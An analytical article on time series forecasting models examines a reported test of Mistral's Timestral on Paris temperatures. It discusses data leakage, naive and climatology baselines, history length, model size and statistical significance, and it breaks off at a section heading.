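Estimates of how much leakage helps vary widely. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a benchmark whose creators unknowingly included three datasets that the developers of TimesFM and two other models had used for training. According to the paper, leakage gave these models a mean squared error "47% - 184%" lower than that of the best models without leakage. An error can't be more than 100% lower, so the figures probably show how much higher the other models' errors were. In that case, the models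 with leakage had 32 to 65% less error. Some of this gap may have other causes, because the comparison is between different models.

Yang and colleagues found a much smaller effect on daily rainfall in the United States. They tested Amazon's Chronos on 299 stretches of data from gauges whose records they had matched, day by day, to its training files, and on 300 stretches from other gauges in the same network and years, whose own records were not in those files. Chronos did slightly worse on the first group, but that group's rain was harder to forecast. After adjusting for this, they estimated that any advantage from training on a record was at most about 5% in cross-entropy, a penalty that is larger when the model gives a lower probability to what actually happened.

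A second experiment may explain why the advantage was so small. Yang and colleagues added exact copies of some series to the training data of several models and continued training. The effect became detectable after 8 to 80 exposures, depending on the model, but Moirai showed none after 320. Chronos's original training probably included each day of the rain records only about once in unmixed form. A small dataset repeated many times in training could have a much larger effect.

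### How fresh the Paris data could be

Weather recorded after Timestral's release on 15 October can't have been in its training data. Labbe published on 20 October, so a test using only that weather could cover at most five days. A longer test must have included weather from before the release, which would be new to Timestral only if its training data ended before that weather was recorded.

Mistral's technical report, *Timestral*, includes neither an end date for the training data nor the names of the real datasets. Only the second stage of training could have included the test days, because the first used no real series. If Labbe's "one summer" was June to August 2026 and the forecasts began where it ended, the test days fell in September, a few weeks before the release. Mistral still had to finish training and run the benchmarks in that time, so it is unlikely to have trained on September's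 weather in Paris, though an outsider can't be sure without a published cutoff.

Only the days to be forecast have to be absent from the training data. Mistral may have trained on part of the three-year history, but that wouldn't reveal the weather on the days that followed. Leakage is also a poor explanation for a lead of a third if its effect is close to the 5% limit that Yang and colleagues found, although they studied rain and a different model.

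Testing on new data has its own problem, because the weather changes from one period to another. Yang and colleagues also tested Chronos on rainfall from June 2024 onwards, after its developers had built the model. The newer data were easier to forecast than older data from the same pool of gauges. This difference was about twice as large as the one between the gauges in the training files and the others, so a comparison of old and new scores meant to measure leakage would mostly have measured a change in the rain.

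The summer of 2026 was France's hottest since 1900, at 3.6 °C above normal, according to Météo-France's *Bilan climatique de l’été 2026 (juin-juillet-août)* (2026). The previous record, from 2003, was 2.7 °C above normal. Baronhay (2026) reported in *« C’est du jamais-vu dans l’histoire »* that on 15 September Paris was due to pass 25 °C for the 100th time that year, which had never happened before.

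In such a season, the choice of test days can decide which baseline is hardest to beat. If Paris was as far above normal as the country as a whole, a forecast of the long-term average would have been 3.6 °C too cold on a typical day. "Repeat yesterday" would have adjusted to the heat within a day. A model tested that summer could have beaten the long-term average easily, but the margin would be weak evidence of how it would do in more ordinary years.

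### Station readings and reconstructed weather

"Paris weather" can mean thermometer readings from one station, or values a computer model has reconstructed for a patch of land. Programmers often use reconstructed data because it covers any location without gaps. One source of such data is Open-Meteo's *Historical Forecast API*, which belongs to a collection of archives built in different ways.

A reanalysis combines old observations with a single weather model to reconstruct past conditions consistently. The best known, ERA5, goes back to 1940 and divides the world into cells about 25 km wide. The Historical Forecast archive joins the first few hours of each successive weather forecast into one continuous series. For France, its sources include a model from the national weather service with cells of about 1.5 km, available since November 2022, which is early enough to provide three years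 of history before autumn 2026. Open-Meteo recommends this archive for accurate data on the last few years but advises against using it for long series, because the underlying models change from version to version.

A 25 km reanalysis cell averages the city with its cooler suburbs, which removes some of the local fluctuations a thermometer would record. Smoother data reduce the errors of every method, but those of "repeat yesterday" fall most, because it copies yesterday's fluctuations into its forecast. In the earlier example of deviations that last for days, noisier readings that lowered the correlation from 0.8 to 0.7 would raise the largest possible gain from 5% to 8%. A model could therefore have a larger lead over "repeat yesterday" on station readings than on a reanalysis without being any better at forecasting.

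An archive assembled from forecasts can also contain artificial jumps. If a new version of the weather model produces temperatures for Paris that are half a degree warmer, a three-year history is more likely to include that jump than a one-summer history.

The ERA5 reanalysis fits its estimate of the atmosphere to all the observations in a 12-hour window at once, so the last values before a forecast may already reflect measurements from a few hours later. A forecaster working in real time wouldn't have those measurements, though the effect is probably small.

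The type of data may not matter much for temperature, since Open-Meteo describes the difference between its forecast-based series and local station data as minimal in Central Europe. It recommends local measurements for rain where they exist.

### A third in Paris and a third on GIFT-Eval

The largest Timestral model scored 0.658 on GIFT-Eval, which means its average error was about 34% lower than seasonal naive's. Labbe found almost exactly the same lead in Paris with three years of history. This is encouraging, because if leaked series were behind the benchmark score, the model should have done noticeably worse on new data, and it apparently didn't. But the two figures measure different things and could agree by coincidence.

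The benchmark figure averages results for different horizons. *Morpheus-2.0* (2026), a paper on another forecasting model, gives separate results for short, medium and long horizons. EXAONE-Forecast had 34% less error than seasonal naive at short horizons and 30% less at long ones. Morpheus-2.0 and Amazon's Chronos-2 almost tied overall, but Chronos-2 was 10% ahead at short horizons and Morpheus-2.0 was 20% ahead at long ones. Timestral's lead on the benchmark could therefore be well above or below 34% at the horizon Labbe used.

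Labbe also compared Timestral with several naive rules, while GIFT-Eval compares every model only with seasonal naive. Beating the best of several rules by a third is a stronger result than beating just one of them by the same margin.

The significance of Labbe's result also depends heavily on which weather variable Labbe forecast. About 73% of the days in Yang and colleagues' rain records were dry, so forecasting no rain every day gave an average MASE of 0.640, or 36% less than the average error of "repeat yesterday" over the history. One of the Chronos models had the same score to four decimal places, because its median forecast was zero on most days. If Labbe forecast daily rainfall, beating "repeat yesterday" by a third would require no skill.

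For temperature, though, a gain of a third would be large, above the 29% limit in the earlier example with normal noise. A real model can exceed that limit if it uses information the example left out. At six in the morning, the latest reading is a better guide to the temperature at seven than yesterday's seven o'clock reading. Over several weeks in autumn, "repeat yesterday" also misses the seasonal cooling, which in Paris is around 4 °C a month. A rule based on the same dates in past years would capture that cooling, so it would be harder to beat.

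### How much one city and one period can show

The test covers only one location, and forecast errors on neighbouring days tend to be similar. If a spell of settled weather favours the "repeat yesterday" baseline today, it will probably do so tomorrow. A test of 30 consecutive days therefore provides less information than a test of 30 days picked from different years.

A simple formula gives the size of this effect. Let dₜ be the rule's miss on day t minus the model's miss, so that a positive value means the model did better. If ρ is the correlation between one day's difference and the next, and it shrinks by the same factor with each further day, then n test days carry about as much information as

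n × (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ)

independent days. With ρ = 0.7, 30 days are worth 30 × 0.3 ÷ 1.7, or about 5. For very short tests the formula is too pessimistic, but an exact calculation still makes five days worth only 1.6. Hourly data don't solve the problem. They turn 30 days into 720 values, but the city has still had only 30 days of weather.

Some invented figures show how this affects a lead of a third. Over 30 days, "repeat yesterday" is off by 2.4 °C on average and the model by 1.6 °C, a difference of 0.8 °C. The daily differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. If the days were independent, the standard error of the average difference would be 1.5 ÷ √30, or 0.27 °C, and chance would be very unlikely to produce a difference of 0.8 °C. With only about five independent days, the standard error is about 0.7 °C, and chance could easily produce the same lead.

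The Diebold–Mariano test, which two economists published in 1995, turns this reasoning into a standard procedure. It starts from the assumption that the two methods are equally accurate in the long run, so that the true average of dₜ is zero. The tester then calculates

DM = d̄ ÷ √(V ÷ n), where V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₖ)

Here d̄ is the average difference, γ₀ is the variance of the daily differences, and γ₁ to γₖ are the covariances between differences one to k days apart. If the two methods are equally accurate, DM falls between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time in a long test. In the example, the covariances make V about 5.7 times as large as γ₀, and DM is 1.2, which is inside that range. A tester who left out the covariances would get a DM of 2.9 and conclude that the model is more accurate.

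The correlation of 0.7 in this example is an assumption. A sudden cold front can make both methods miss by a similar amount, and these shared misses cancel in the difference. The differences may therefore be less correlated than the errors, and a tester should estimate their correlation from the data, although an estimate from only a month of data is unreliable. The test also assumes that the differences behave the same way throughout the period, which is doubtful if the period runs from a heatwave into autumn.

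Repeating the forecast from many start dates is the most direct way to get more information, especially if the dates are well apart:

| One-day forecasts in the test | Roughly equivalent independent days, if ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 30 consecutive days | 5 |
| 52 consecutive days | 9 |
| One day a week for a year | 44 |
| Every day for a year | 64 |

One forecast a week for a year gives almost five times as much information as 52 forecasts on consecutive days, because the correlation has nearly disappeared after a week. Weekly forecasts also cover all four seasons. Longer forecasts overlap when their start dates are close. Two seven-day forecasts that start a day apart share six of their target days, so the second adds little.

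Using more start dates means including older weather, which Timestral may have seen in training. In October 2026, a test across a whole year had to use mostly weather from before the model's release. For a lead as large as a third, the longer test would probably still be better, because leakage might give the model an unfair advantage of a few per cent, whereas a few days of unusual weather could create or hide the entire lead.

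Testing more locations would also help, if they are far enough apart. In Yang and colleagues' study, gauges outside the training data were typically 39 km from the nearest gauge in it, and the two groups' records were clearly correlated. Records from a station in Versailles would mostly duplicate those from Paris. A city in another climate would add more information, and if temperatures there were steadier, the result could also shift in favour of "repeat yesterday".

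A single loss in Paris also doesn't establish that Timestral generally loses when it has only one summer of history, since a narrow loss one month could become a narrow win the next.

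## How the length of the history changes a forecast

Labbe used the same parameters for the largest Timestral in both Paris comparisons, so "the model was not the variable" is literally true for that model. But how much a longer history helps depends on the model, and some models gain nothing from it. The two results also don't show why three years helped so much, though the most likely reason is that a history of one summer includes no autumn data.

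### What one summer leaves out

One summer of hourly temperatures contains about 90 daily cycles but no autumn. When September turns cool, nothing in that history distinguishes a seasonal decline from a passing cool spell, and every cool spell that summer ended with a return to warmth. Three years of history include three autumns in which the temperature kept falling.

A simple wave gives the size of the seasonal change. Suppose the normal temperature for each day is

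c(t) = M + A cos(2πt/365)

where t is the number of days since the warmest point of the year, M is the yearly mean and A is 8 °C. The steepest change is 2πA/365, or 0.14 °C a day, and comes in October and April. Someone who repeats the last value for 30 days in October will miss by 0.14 °C on the first day and about 4 °C on the last from this cause alone. The average miss is about 2 °C.

Official figures support the choice of 8 °C. Météo-France's *Fiche climatologique* (2025) for the Paris-Montsouris station gives average temperatures for 1991–2020 of 5.4 °C in January and 20.9 °C in July. Half the difference is 7.75 °C, and it would be slightly larger if monthly averages didn't flatten the peaks. The average drops from 17.2 °C in September to 13.2 °C in October and 8.7 °C in November, a fall of 0.13 to 0.15 °C a day.

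The seasonal error and the error from the weather sometimes cancel, so the average combined error is less than the sum of the two averages. In the earlier example, daily deviations from normal had a standard deviation of 3 °C and a correlation of 0.8 from one day to the next. Without seasonal change, repeating the latest day's temperature for 30 days gives an average error of 3.1 °C. The October decline raises it to 3.6 °C. For a forecast of the next day only, the decline adds less than 0.01 °C to the average error.

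So far this is a weakness only of "repeat yesterday", the rule that beat Timestral. The missing autumn can explain Timestral's loss only if it hurts the model's forecasts more than the rule's. That could happen if the model's forecasts drift back towards the summer average.

June, July and August in Paris average 20.2 °C. A forecaster who had seen only those months might take 20.2 °C as normal and expect any deviation from it to shrink by a fifth each day. On a typical mid-September day of 17.2 °C, this forecaster would predict 17.8 °C for the next day and 19.5 °C for a week later, when the normal would be about 16.4 °C. The forecaster's average error would be 1.55 °C one day ahead and 3.6 °C a week ahead, compared with 1.52 °C and 3.1 °C for repeating the latest day's temperature. Repeating the latest day involves no assumption about what is normal, so its next-day forecasts follow the seasonal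 cooling with a one-day lag.

It wouldn't help much to know that temperatures follow a yearly cycle. Suppose the forecaster fits a one-year wave to the daily temperatures up to 31 August and uses it to estimate the normal temperature for 30 September. With the same weather as before, the standard error of that estimate is roughly as follows:

| History up to 31 August | Standard error for 30 September |
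|---|---|
| One summer | 7 °C |
| Six months | 2.6 °C |
| One year | 0.8 °C |
| Three years | 0.5 °C |

Most of the improvement comes with the first full year of history. Timestral might need more than a year, because it receives no dates and a single rise and fall in temperature could be a one-off event. Adding a calendar as an extra series wouldn't make up for having only one summer of data, because that history contains no October from which to learn that October is cool.

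The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Three years of history also include other summers, which would matter if Labbe's single summer was that of 2026. An average year in 1991–2020 had 55 days of 25 °C or more, according to Météo-France, compared with a record 100 in 2026. That heat would look normal in a history of that summer alone. A longer history also shows more reliably how long warm and cool spells usually last.

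Testing histories of intermediate length would help to separate these causes. If the yearly cycle is the main cause, the error should fall sharply when the history becomes long enough to include the previous autumn, and perhaps again when it includes a second autumn. If the main cause is having more examples of ordinary weather, the error should fall more smoothly. All the forecasts would have to cover the same days.

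### Counting values and counting cycles

The number of values in each history depends on how often someone read the thermometer. Timestral processes them in patches of 32:

| | One summer | Three years |
|---|---|---|
| Daily values | 92 | 1,095 |
| Patches of daily values | 3 | 35 |
| Hourly values | 2,208 | 26,280 |
| Patches of hourly values | 69 | 822 |

Three years of hourly data use 80% of Timestral's 32,768-step context, and a fourth year would not fit. Chronos-2 has a limit of 8,192 steps, according to Le Fil IA. That is 341 days of hourly data, less than one yearly cycle, so repeating the three-year test on Chronos-2 would require coarser data.

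If Labbe's data were daily, the model received only three patches in the one-summer test, and the last was not full. Its poor result might then have come as much from the short input as from the missing autumn.

The number of values in a history is a poor guide to how many daily and weekly cycles it covers. Mistral measured speed by forecasting one day ahead from three weeks of 15-minute readings. Those 2,016 values are almost as many as in a summer of hourly data, but they cover only 21 daily cycles and three weekly ones. This may be plenty for a forecast of the next day.

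A history can cover more time with the same number of values by mixing fine and coarse resolutions. The *Cisco Time Series Model Technical Report* (2025) compares a model that accepts such a mix with others that accept only one resolution. For example, 512 hourly values and 512 daily ones would cover the last three weeks by the hour and the last 17 months by the day, which is enough for a whole yearly cycle.

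### Experiments with longer and shorter histories

The closest parallel to the Paris result comes from electricity. Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, tested six foundation models on Poland's hourly electricity load over 17 months of 2024 and 2025. They kept the horizon at 24 hours and extended the history from 120 hours to 624. Chronos-2's error fell from 6.70% to 4.4%, or by about a third. (The percentage is each miss divided by the average of the forecast and the actual value.)

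Electricity use differs between weekdays and weekends, and this weekly cycle mattered for the forecast. The five-day history was too short to include a full cycle, while the 26-day history included more than three. However, the experiment didn't isolate the weekly cycle as the cause, because the longer history also contained about five times as many daily cycles.

Chronos-2's forecast ranges also improved with more history. A range meant to contain 80% of outcomes should miss 20% of them. The actual share of misses differed from 20% by 17 percentage points with 120 hours of history and by 4 points with 624 hours.

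*Probabilistic Forecasting for Building Energy Systems using Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) found a similar threshold when it varied the history used to forecast a building's occupancy. Errors were high with 48 hours or less, and accuracy improved up to 480 steps, which covered five working days. The models' training histories had at most 512 steps, and the paper advises users not to exceed the training length. Three years of hourly data are within Timestral's training length only because of its second stage of training. The context in the first stage was shorter than a year of hourly values.

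*Revisiting the Generic Transformer* shows the effect with much longer histories in one example, which compares forecasts by models with contexts of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 values. According to the paper, the shorter contexts may fail to capture a repeating pattern, and the longer ones are more reliable for general use. Because this is a single example, it doesn't show how often shorter contexts miss such a pattern.

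More history did not always improve forecasts. *Olivia* (2026) compares three versions of a small forecasting model, with contexts of 512, 1,024 and 1,536 values, on four datasets. The version with the shortest context was usually the best or close to it, and the longer contexts sometimes gave slightly worse forecasts. A rival model, SEMPO, showed a similar pattern. The versions with longer contexts also had more parameters, so this comparison, unlike Labbe's, did not hold the model fixed.

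The result conflicts with Labbe's less than it seems to. With hourly data, 512 values cover three weeks and 1,536 cover nine. The extra six weeks would mostly repeat the daily and weekly cycles already in the shorter history, without adding a yearly cycle.

Michael and colleagues also found a case where a longer history stopped helping. They forecast vehicle counts at a junction in the Romanian city of Iași 60 seconds ahead, using one count per second. The error of Google's TimesFM fell from 36% with 180 seconds of history to 21% with 1,260, then rose to 22.5% with 2,460. Michael and colleagues suggest that too much history can add noise. But a forecast can't begin until its full history is available, so the test with the longest history had to skip the first 41 minutes of a recording that lasted only about two hours. The small rise could therefore come from scoring a different stretch of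 traffic.

PatchTST, a neural network trained separately for each forecast, did much worse with more history on the same data, with its error rising from 31.5% to 52%. The same change helped TimesFM, so the effect of more history in this experiment depended on the model.

Old data can increase a simple rule's error even more. Michael and colleagues forecast prices five trading days ahead for an investment fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. When they extended the history from 25 days to 509, the error of the foundation model TiRex fell slightly, from 1.40% to 1.26%. The error of a rule that forecast the average of the whole history rose from 2.50% to 14.83%, because share prices had risen and the average included two years of lower prices.

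*From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes the history of a series as "a single dependent path, often nonstationary", so neighbouring values are alike and the rule behind them may change. These properties make forecasting difficult in general, but Paris temperatures are a favourable case because their large seasonal cycle repeats every year and three years are too short for the climate to change much.

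### What simple rules can do with three years

A longer history also makes better simple rules possible, which is the main rival to crediting the model. Climatology, unlike "repeat yesterday", can use the whole record. Its forecast for a given date is

c̄ = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₖ) ÷ k

Here y₁ to yₖ are the temperatures on that date in each of the last k years. One summer of history contains no values to average for a day in September, but three years of history contain three.

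A combined rule also takes the current weather into account. It adds a shrinking share of today's deviation, as in the earlier example of noise that lasts for days:

ŷₜ₊ₕ = c̄ₜ₊ₕ + rʰ(yₜ − c̄ₜ)

Here r is the correlation between one day and the next. For a distant date, the added term is close to zero, so the forecast is almost the same as climatology.

The next table applies these rules to the October example, assuming the forecaster knows the normal temperatures exactly. Each figure is the average error over all the days in the forecast.

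| Length of forecast | Repeat the latest day | Climatology | Climatology plus shrinking deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.52 °C | 2.39 °C | 1.44 °C |
| 7 days | 2.50 °C | 2.39 °C | 2.06 °C |
| 30 days | 3.64 °C | 2.39 °C | 2.31 °C |

Over 30 days, climatology has 34% less error than repeating the latest day, and the combined rule has 36% less. Labbe reports the same lead for Timestral, but the combined rule achieves it without a neural network.

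Three years of data can give a good estimate of the normal temperatures. Averaging the three values for each date leaves a lot of chance weather in the result and gives an error of 2.76 °C over the 30 days. Fitting a yearly wave to the whole record smooths most of that out and gives an error of 2.42 °C, 33% less than repeating the latest day. Using last year's value for each date gives 3.39 °C, so a tester who tried only that rule and repeating the latest day could conclude that yearly data are of little use without a foundation model.

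These results are for an idealised climate, and real years differ more from each other. The combined rule leads by only 5% one day ahead, so it couldn't explain a lead of a third in a test of next-day forecasts of daily temperatures.

It is unclear whether the "everything" that Timestral beat in Labbe's test includes climatology, and the meaning of the result depends heavily on this. In the October example, no forecast of any length could beat both "repeat the latest day" and climatology by more than about 16%. A lead of a third over both would be remarkable for daily temperatures, which makes it somewhat more likely that Labbe's rules did not include a good climatology. Hourly readings or another weather variable might leave more room for improvement, however.

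Climatology can also be a weak baseline if the tester averages the wrong years. Bismans and Jaoul-Grammare (2026), in *The Temperature Evolution in Paris (1659–2025)*, estimate that the city has warmed by 0.45 °C per decade since 1976. The official averages for 1991–2020 are centred on 2005, so at that rate they would be about 0.9 °C too cool for 2026. An average of the last three years would be less than 0.1 °C too cool, but it would be more affected by chance variation. A tester can use the long record to estimate the shape of the seasonal cycle and the last few years to set its average temperature.

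In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, the statistician Hyndman (2026) advises organisations to check first that the statistical baseline is well implemented. Hyndman warns that researchers often claim a win for a foundation model after comparing it with a poorly tuned classical method. The equivalent mistake in the Paris test would be to give the model three years of data and compare it only with rules that use one day of data or a single date from last year. Cisco's comparison avoids this for one of its baselines, an ARIMA model refitted automatically to each history.

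If Labbe tried no rule that made full use of the three years, the win shows the value of the data as much as the value of the model. Timestral may have done little more than recover the normal temperature for the season. That would still have saved the user the work of choosing a wave to fit the seasons and estimating how fast deviations from it fade, but a few lines of code could have produced a similar forecast.

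## Why a small model can match a large one

With three years of Paris weather, the 5M Timestral matched the 209M model in Labbe's test, which has 40 times as many parameters. The files take up 21 MB and 837 MB, but file size is a loose measure of what a model has learned. When Mistral ran the models with two bytes per parameter instead of four, which halves their size, the forecasts changed by less than 0.2%, according to *Timestral*.

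Labbe's summary reports no error figures for either model size, so "matched" could mean identical errors or a gap of several per cent. The gap on public benchmarks is also only several per cent, so the two results may not conflict.

### Accuracy and speed by size

The table shows each model's error relative to seasonal naive on the three benchmarks, with the fev-bench skill scores converted back into errors. The last column gives the time each model takes to make one forecast on a server processor.

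| Model | File size | GIFT-Eval | TIME | fev-bench | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral-5M | 21 MB | 0.705 | 0.652 | 0.655 | 17 ms |
| Timestral-28M | 111 MB | 0.678 | 0.638 | 0.627 | 31 ms |
| Timestral-123M | 490 MB | 0.659 | 0.628 | 0.608 | 85 ms |
| Timestral-209M | 837 MB | 0.658 | 0.626 | 0.605 | 113 ms |

The smallest model has 7% more error than the largest on GIFT-Eval, 4% more on TIME and 8% more on fev-bench. Almost none of this difference comes from the step from 123M to 209M parameters, since the two models are within 0.2% of each other on GIFT-Eval and TIME and within 0.5% on fev-bench. The technical report cites that step as a reason to train larger models. The results on IND-Eval's industrial data are better evidence, since the 209M model had 2.6% less error there than the 123M model and 6.6% less than the 28M model.

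The technical report's times are for forecasting one day ahead from three weeks of 15-minute readings, on eight processor threads. They include a second run on the series turned upside down, which Mistral averages with the first. Mistral's announcement doesn't mention the second run, and gives 10 ms for the 5M model and 140 ms for the 209M on the same task. The larger model therefore takes 7 times as long according to the report and 14 times as long according to the announcement. On a single thread, the report gives 16 ms for the 5M model and 345 ms for the 209M.

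For one city, the difference in speed hardly matters. Even with Timestral's longest context, a forecast takes 0.12 seconds with the smallest model and 1.3 seconds with the largest. But a company that forecasts 100,000 series every 15 minutes would need 2 processor cores for the 5M model and 32 for the 209M model.

### Size compared with data and method

Parameter counts are a poor guide to accuracy across different model families. These are GIFT-Eval scores from The Forecasting Company, *Timestral* and the model card of *TimeTron v2 33M*:

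| Model | Parameters | GIFT-Eval MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Timestral-5M | 5.2M | 0.7049 |
| Timestral-28M | 27.8M | 0.6780 |
| TimeTron v2 | 33.5M | 0.8794 |
| TiRex-2 | 82.5M | 0.6973 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 200M | 0.7050 |
| TimesFM-3 | 331M | 0.6668 |
| Toto 2.0 | 2.45B | 0.6956 |

Timestral-28M has 23% less error than TimeTron v2, which is slightly larger. TimeTron's developer trained it on a single rented graphics card to imitate the internal workings of Chronos-2. Timestral-5M ties with TimesFM-2.5, which is about 40 times its size. *Super-Linear* (2025) describes a very simple model that combines linear forecasters. It has only 2.5 million parameters but is competitive with several larger Transformers of its time.

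TiRex-2 and Toto 2.0 perform almost equally well, although Toto has 30 times as many parameters. The extra parameters may still help, because the two models were also trained on different data. *TiRex-2* (2026) lists many public training datasets, including road traffic, air quality and the energy use of buildings. Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) trained Toto 2.0 only on artificial series and measurements from Datadog's own computer systems, so it had to forecast traffic and weather without having trained on real examples of either.

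In *Moirai 2.0*, Liu, Aksu and colleagues (2025) changed one aspect of their small model at a time. New training data lowered its GIFT-Eval MASE from 0.929 to 0.850, and training with the pinball loss lowered it to 0.744. The second gain comes partly from matching the training loss to the score, since MASE measures absolute error and the pinball loss at the 50% quantile is half the absolute error. Each change made more difference than model size does across the whole Timestral range.

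### Training the same model at several sizes

Experiments within one family give a clearer view of size, but their results disagree. Liu and colleagues found that larger versions of Moirai 2.0 were worse:

| Moirai 2.0 version | Parameters | GIFT-Eval MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 11.4M | 0.728 |
| Base | 87.1M | 0.732 |
| Large | 305M | 0.743 |

The small model may have matched the large one because it had already learned everything it could from the training data. Unsuitable training settings could also be the cause. Khwaja and colleagues note that the best learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters, can differ tenfold between narrow and wide networks.

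The Toto 2.0 team tuned the settings on a 10M-parameter model and transferred them to five others, using a method that keeps the best learning rate the same at every width. The MASE on GIFT-Eval fell with each increase in size, from 0.757 with 4M parameters to 0.719 with 22M, 0.703 with 313M, 0.699 with 1B and 0.696 with 2.5B. More than half of the improvement came from the first step, and the last eightfold increase, from 313M to 2.5B, reduced the error by only 1%. The three larger models also trained on about 50% more data than the two smaller ones, so size may not explain all of the improvement. On TIME, the 1B model was very slightly worse than the 313M model.

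Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, looked for a general pattern in 21 released models. They ran them on 23 tasks from GIFT-Eval with different lengths of history and fitted this formula:

log R = 0.966 + 0.043 log H − 0.362 log L − 0.00185 log N log L + 0.0222 (log L)²

R is the error relative to seasonal naive, H is the horizon, L is the number of past values and N is the number of parameters in millions. N appears only in a product with L, so a larger model helps more when the history is longer. With 2,048 past values, the formula predicts that doubling the parameters reduces the error by about 1%. It predicts a 5% reduction from Timestral's smallest size to its largest, or 6% with 8,192 past values. Timestral's actual improvement on GIFT-Eval is 6.7%.

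The 21 models differ in age, data and design as well as size, so some of the improvement that the formula attributes to size could come from those other differences. To test this, Dai and colleagues refitted the formula without the Toto 2.0 models and used it to predict those models' errors. Averaged over horizons, the predictions were off by 1.1% with 2,048 past values and 1.5% with 4,096. For individual combinations of model, history and horizon, the original formula was off by about 10%, which is more than the effect of going from 5M to 209M parameters.

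In the same formula, the length of the history affects the error more than the size of the model does. For a 209M-parameter model, extending the history from 512 to 2,048 values reduces the error by 8.5%. The improvement stops at around 4,300 values, or six months of hourly data. Paris doesn't fit that average, because extending the history from one summer to three years seems to have cut the error by more than a third.

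Timestral also does worse with less history. In *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, Sikder and Pillutla (2026) cut the 209M model's history to 512 values on 12 GIFT-Eval configurations, and its error rose by 29%. The average effect across the benchmark may be smaller, because two older models lost more accuracy on these 12 configurations than on 58 others. It would probably still exceed the 7% gap between the largest and smallest Timestral models. On this evidence, history matters more than size, though "the model was not the variable" is an exaggeration as a general rule.

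### What a larger model can add

Dai and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical account of when size should help. Suppose the rule behind a series has several parts, such as a daily cycle, a yearly cycle and the tendency of warm spells to last. A model may be able to use some parts and not others. In slightly simplified notation, the variance of its error is

V = σ² + Σ vⱼ ÷ (1 + L kⱼ) over the parts it can use + Σ vⱼ over the parts it can't

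Here σ² is the variance of the noise, vⱼ is the variance that part j contributes, and kⱼ reflects how quickly the history reveals that part. The average absolute error is √(2V/π). If a larger network can use more parts, some terms move from the second sum to the first, where a long history shrinks them towards zero.

In one example, the noise variance is 1 and the history is long enough for both models to learn the three parts above almost perfectly. If the series has no other parts, V is 1 for both models and they tie. If it also has a fourth part with a variance of 0.15 that only the large model can use, the small model's V rises to 1.15. Its average miss is then √1.15, or 1.07, times the large model's, the same 7% gap as on GIFT-Eval. If the history is so short that L k is only 0.25 for the fourth part, the large model can hardly use that part either, and the gap shrinks to about 1%.

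On this account, the performance gap between the two sizes should be largest with three years of data, but Labbe found them tied there. If the tie is real, the most likely explanation is that Paris weather contains few patterns beyond those the 5M model can already use. The combined rule for daily temperatures in the October example needed only the yearly mean, the size and timing of the seasonal wave, and the correlation between one day and the next, and five million parameters are plenty to capture those four numbers. Mistral also trained all four models on the same artificial series with trends and cycles, so even the smallest was trained on many patterns of this kind.

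A benchmark contains many other kinds of series. If the 5M and 209M models tied on half of the GIFT-Eval configurations, the small model's error would have to be about 15% higher on the other half to produce the overall gap of 7% (1.072² ≈ 1.15). A user with data like the tied half would gain no accuracy from the larger model.

Gaps between other models do vary this much. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) sorts benchmark series into eight groups by their structure. On short-horizon tasks, TimesFM-3 had 8% less error than Chronos-2 in one group and the same error in another. At medium horizons, Chronos-2 had 14% less error than TimesFM-3 in one group, although it has only about a third as many parameters and a worse overall score. On fev-bench, The Forecasting Company's t0-beta beat the largest Toto, which is almost ten times its size, on 29 of the 42 tasks with covariates but only 17 of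 the 58 without.

### Why a tie on one series is weak evidence

Labbe's test may also have shown a tie only because it was too small to reveal a difference. If the 209M model misses by 1.6 °C on average and the 5M model has 7% more error, as on GIFT-Eval, the difference is about 0.11 °C. The daily difference between their errors might have a standard deviation of only 0.4 °C, since two models with the same training will make many of the same mistakes.

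If 30 consecutive days carry as much information as five independent ones, as in the earlier example, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.18 °C. Even if the measured difference were zero, the true difference could plausibly be 0.35 °C or more in either direction, about a fifth of the large model's error.

Sikder and Pillutla use the standard that a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, which means the difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error. Meeting this standard for a difference of 0.115 °C takes about 95 independent days, or a little over a year and a half of consecutive days if the daily differences are as strongly correlated as in the earlier example.

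Small differences are hard to detect on benchmarks too. Sikder and Pillutla calculated that GIFT-Eval, whose 97 configurations come from only 28 datasets, can typically detect only differences of about 5% or more between neighbouring entries in its top ten. The 7% gap between the smallest and largest Timestral models is a little above that threshold, and the 0.2% gap between the two largest is far below it. The threshold may be lower for two sizes of the same model, because their errors are probably more correlated than those of unrelated models. The 209M model also beats the 5M model on all six benchmark measures, so the larger model is probably better on average, even if it is not better in Paris.

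To show that the small model is as good as the large one for Paris, a tester would have to choose an acceptable difference in advance, such as 3%, and collect enough forecasts to rule out a larger one. The forecasts would be quick to compute. At the speeds reported in *Timestral*, making daily forecasts for ten cities for a year, each from three years of hourly data, would take about an hour with the 209M model and six minutes with the 5M model.

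## Other tests of forecasting models against simple baselines

Labbe's mixed result, a loss to "repeat yesterday" in one setting and a clear lead in another, is fairly typical. Foundation models usually beat simple methods when results are averaged over many datasets. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* lists GIFT-Eval scores in which all three zero-shot foundation models had a lower overall error than every statistical method and every separately trained neural network. In a test on only one kind of data, the outcome depends much more on the horizon, how closely each day resembles the last, and which simple rules the tester tries.

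Sikder and Pillutla also ran Timestral independently, on GIFT-Eval data. As of early December 2026, nobody else appears to have published a comparison of Timestral with naive rules, and Mistral does not appear to have replied to Labbe. The remaining evidence therefore comes from tests of other models.

### Temperature and soil moisture in Australia

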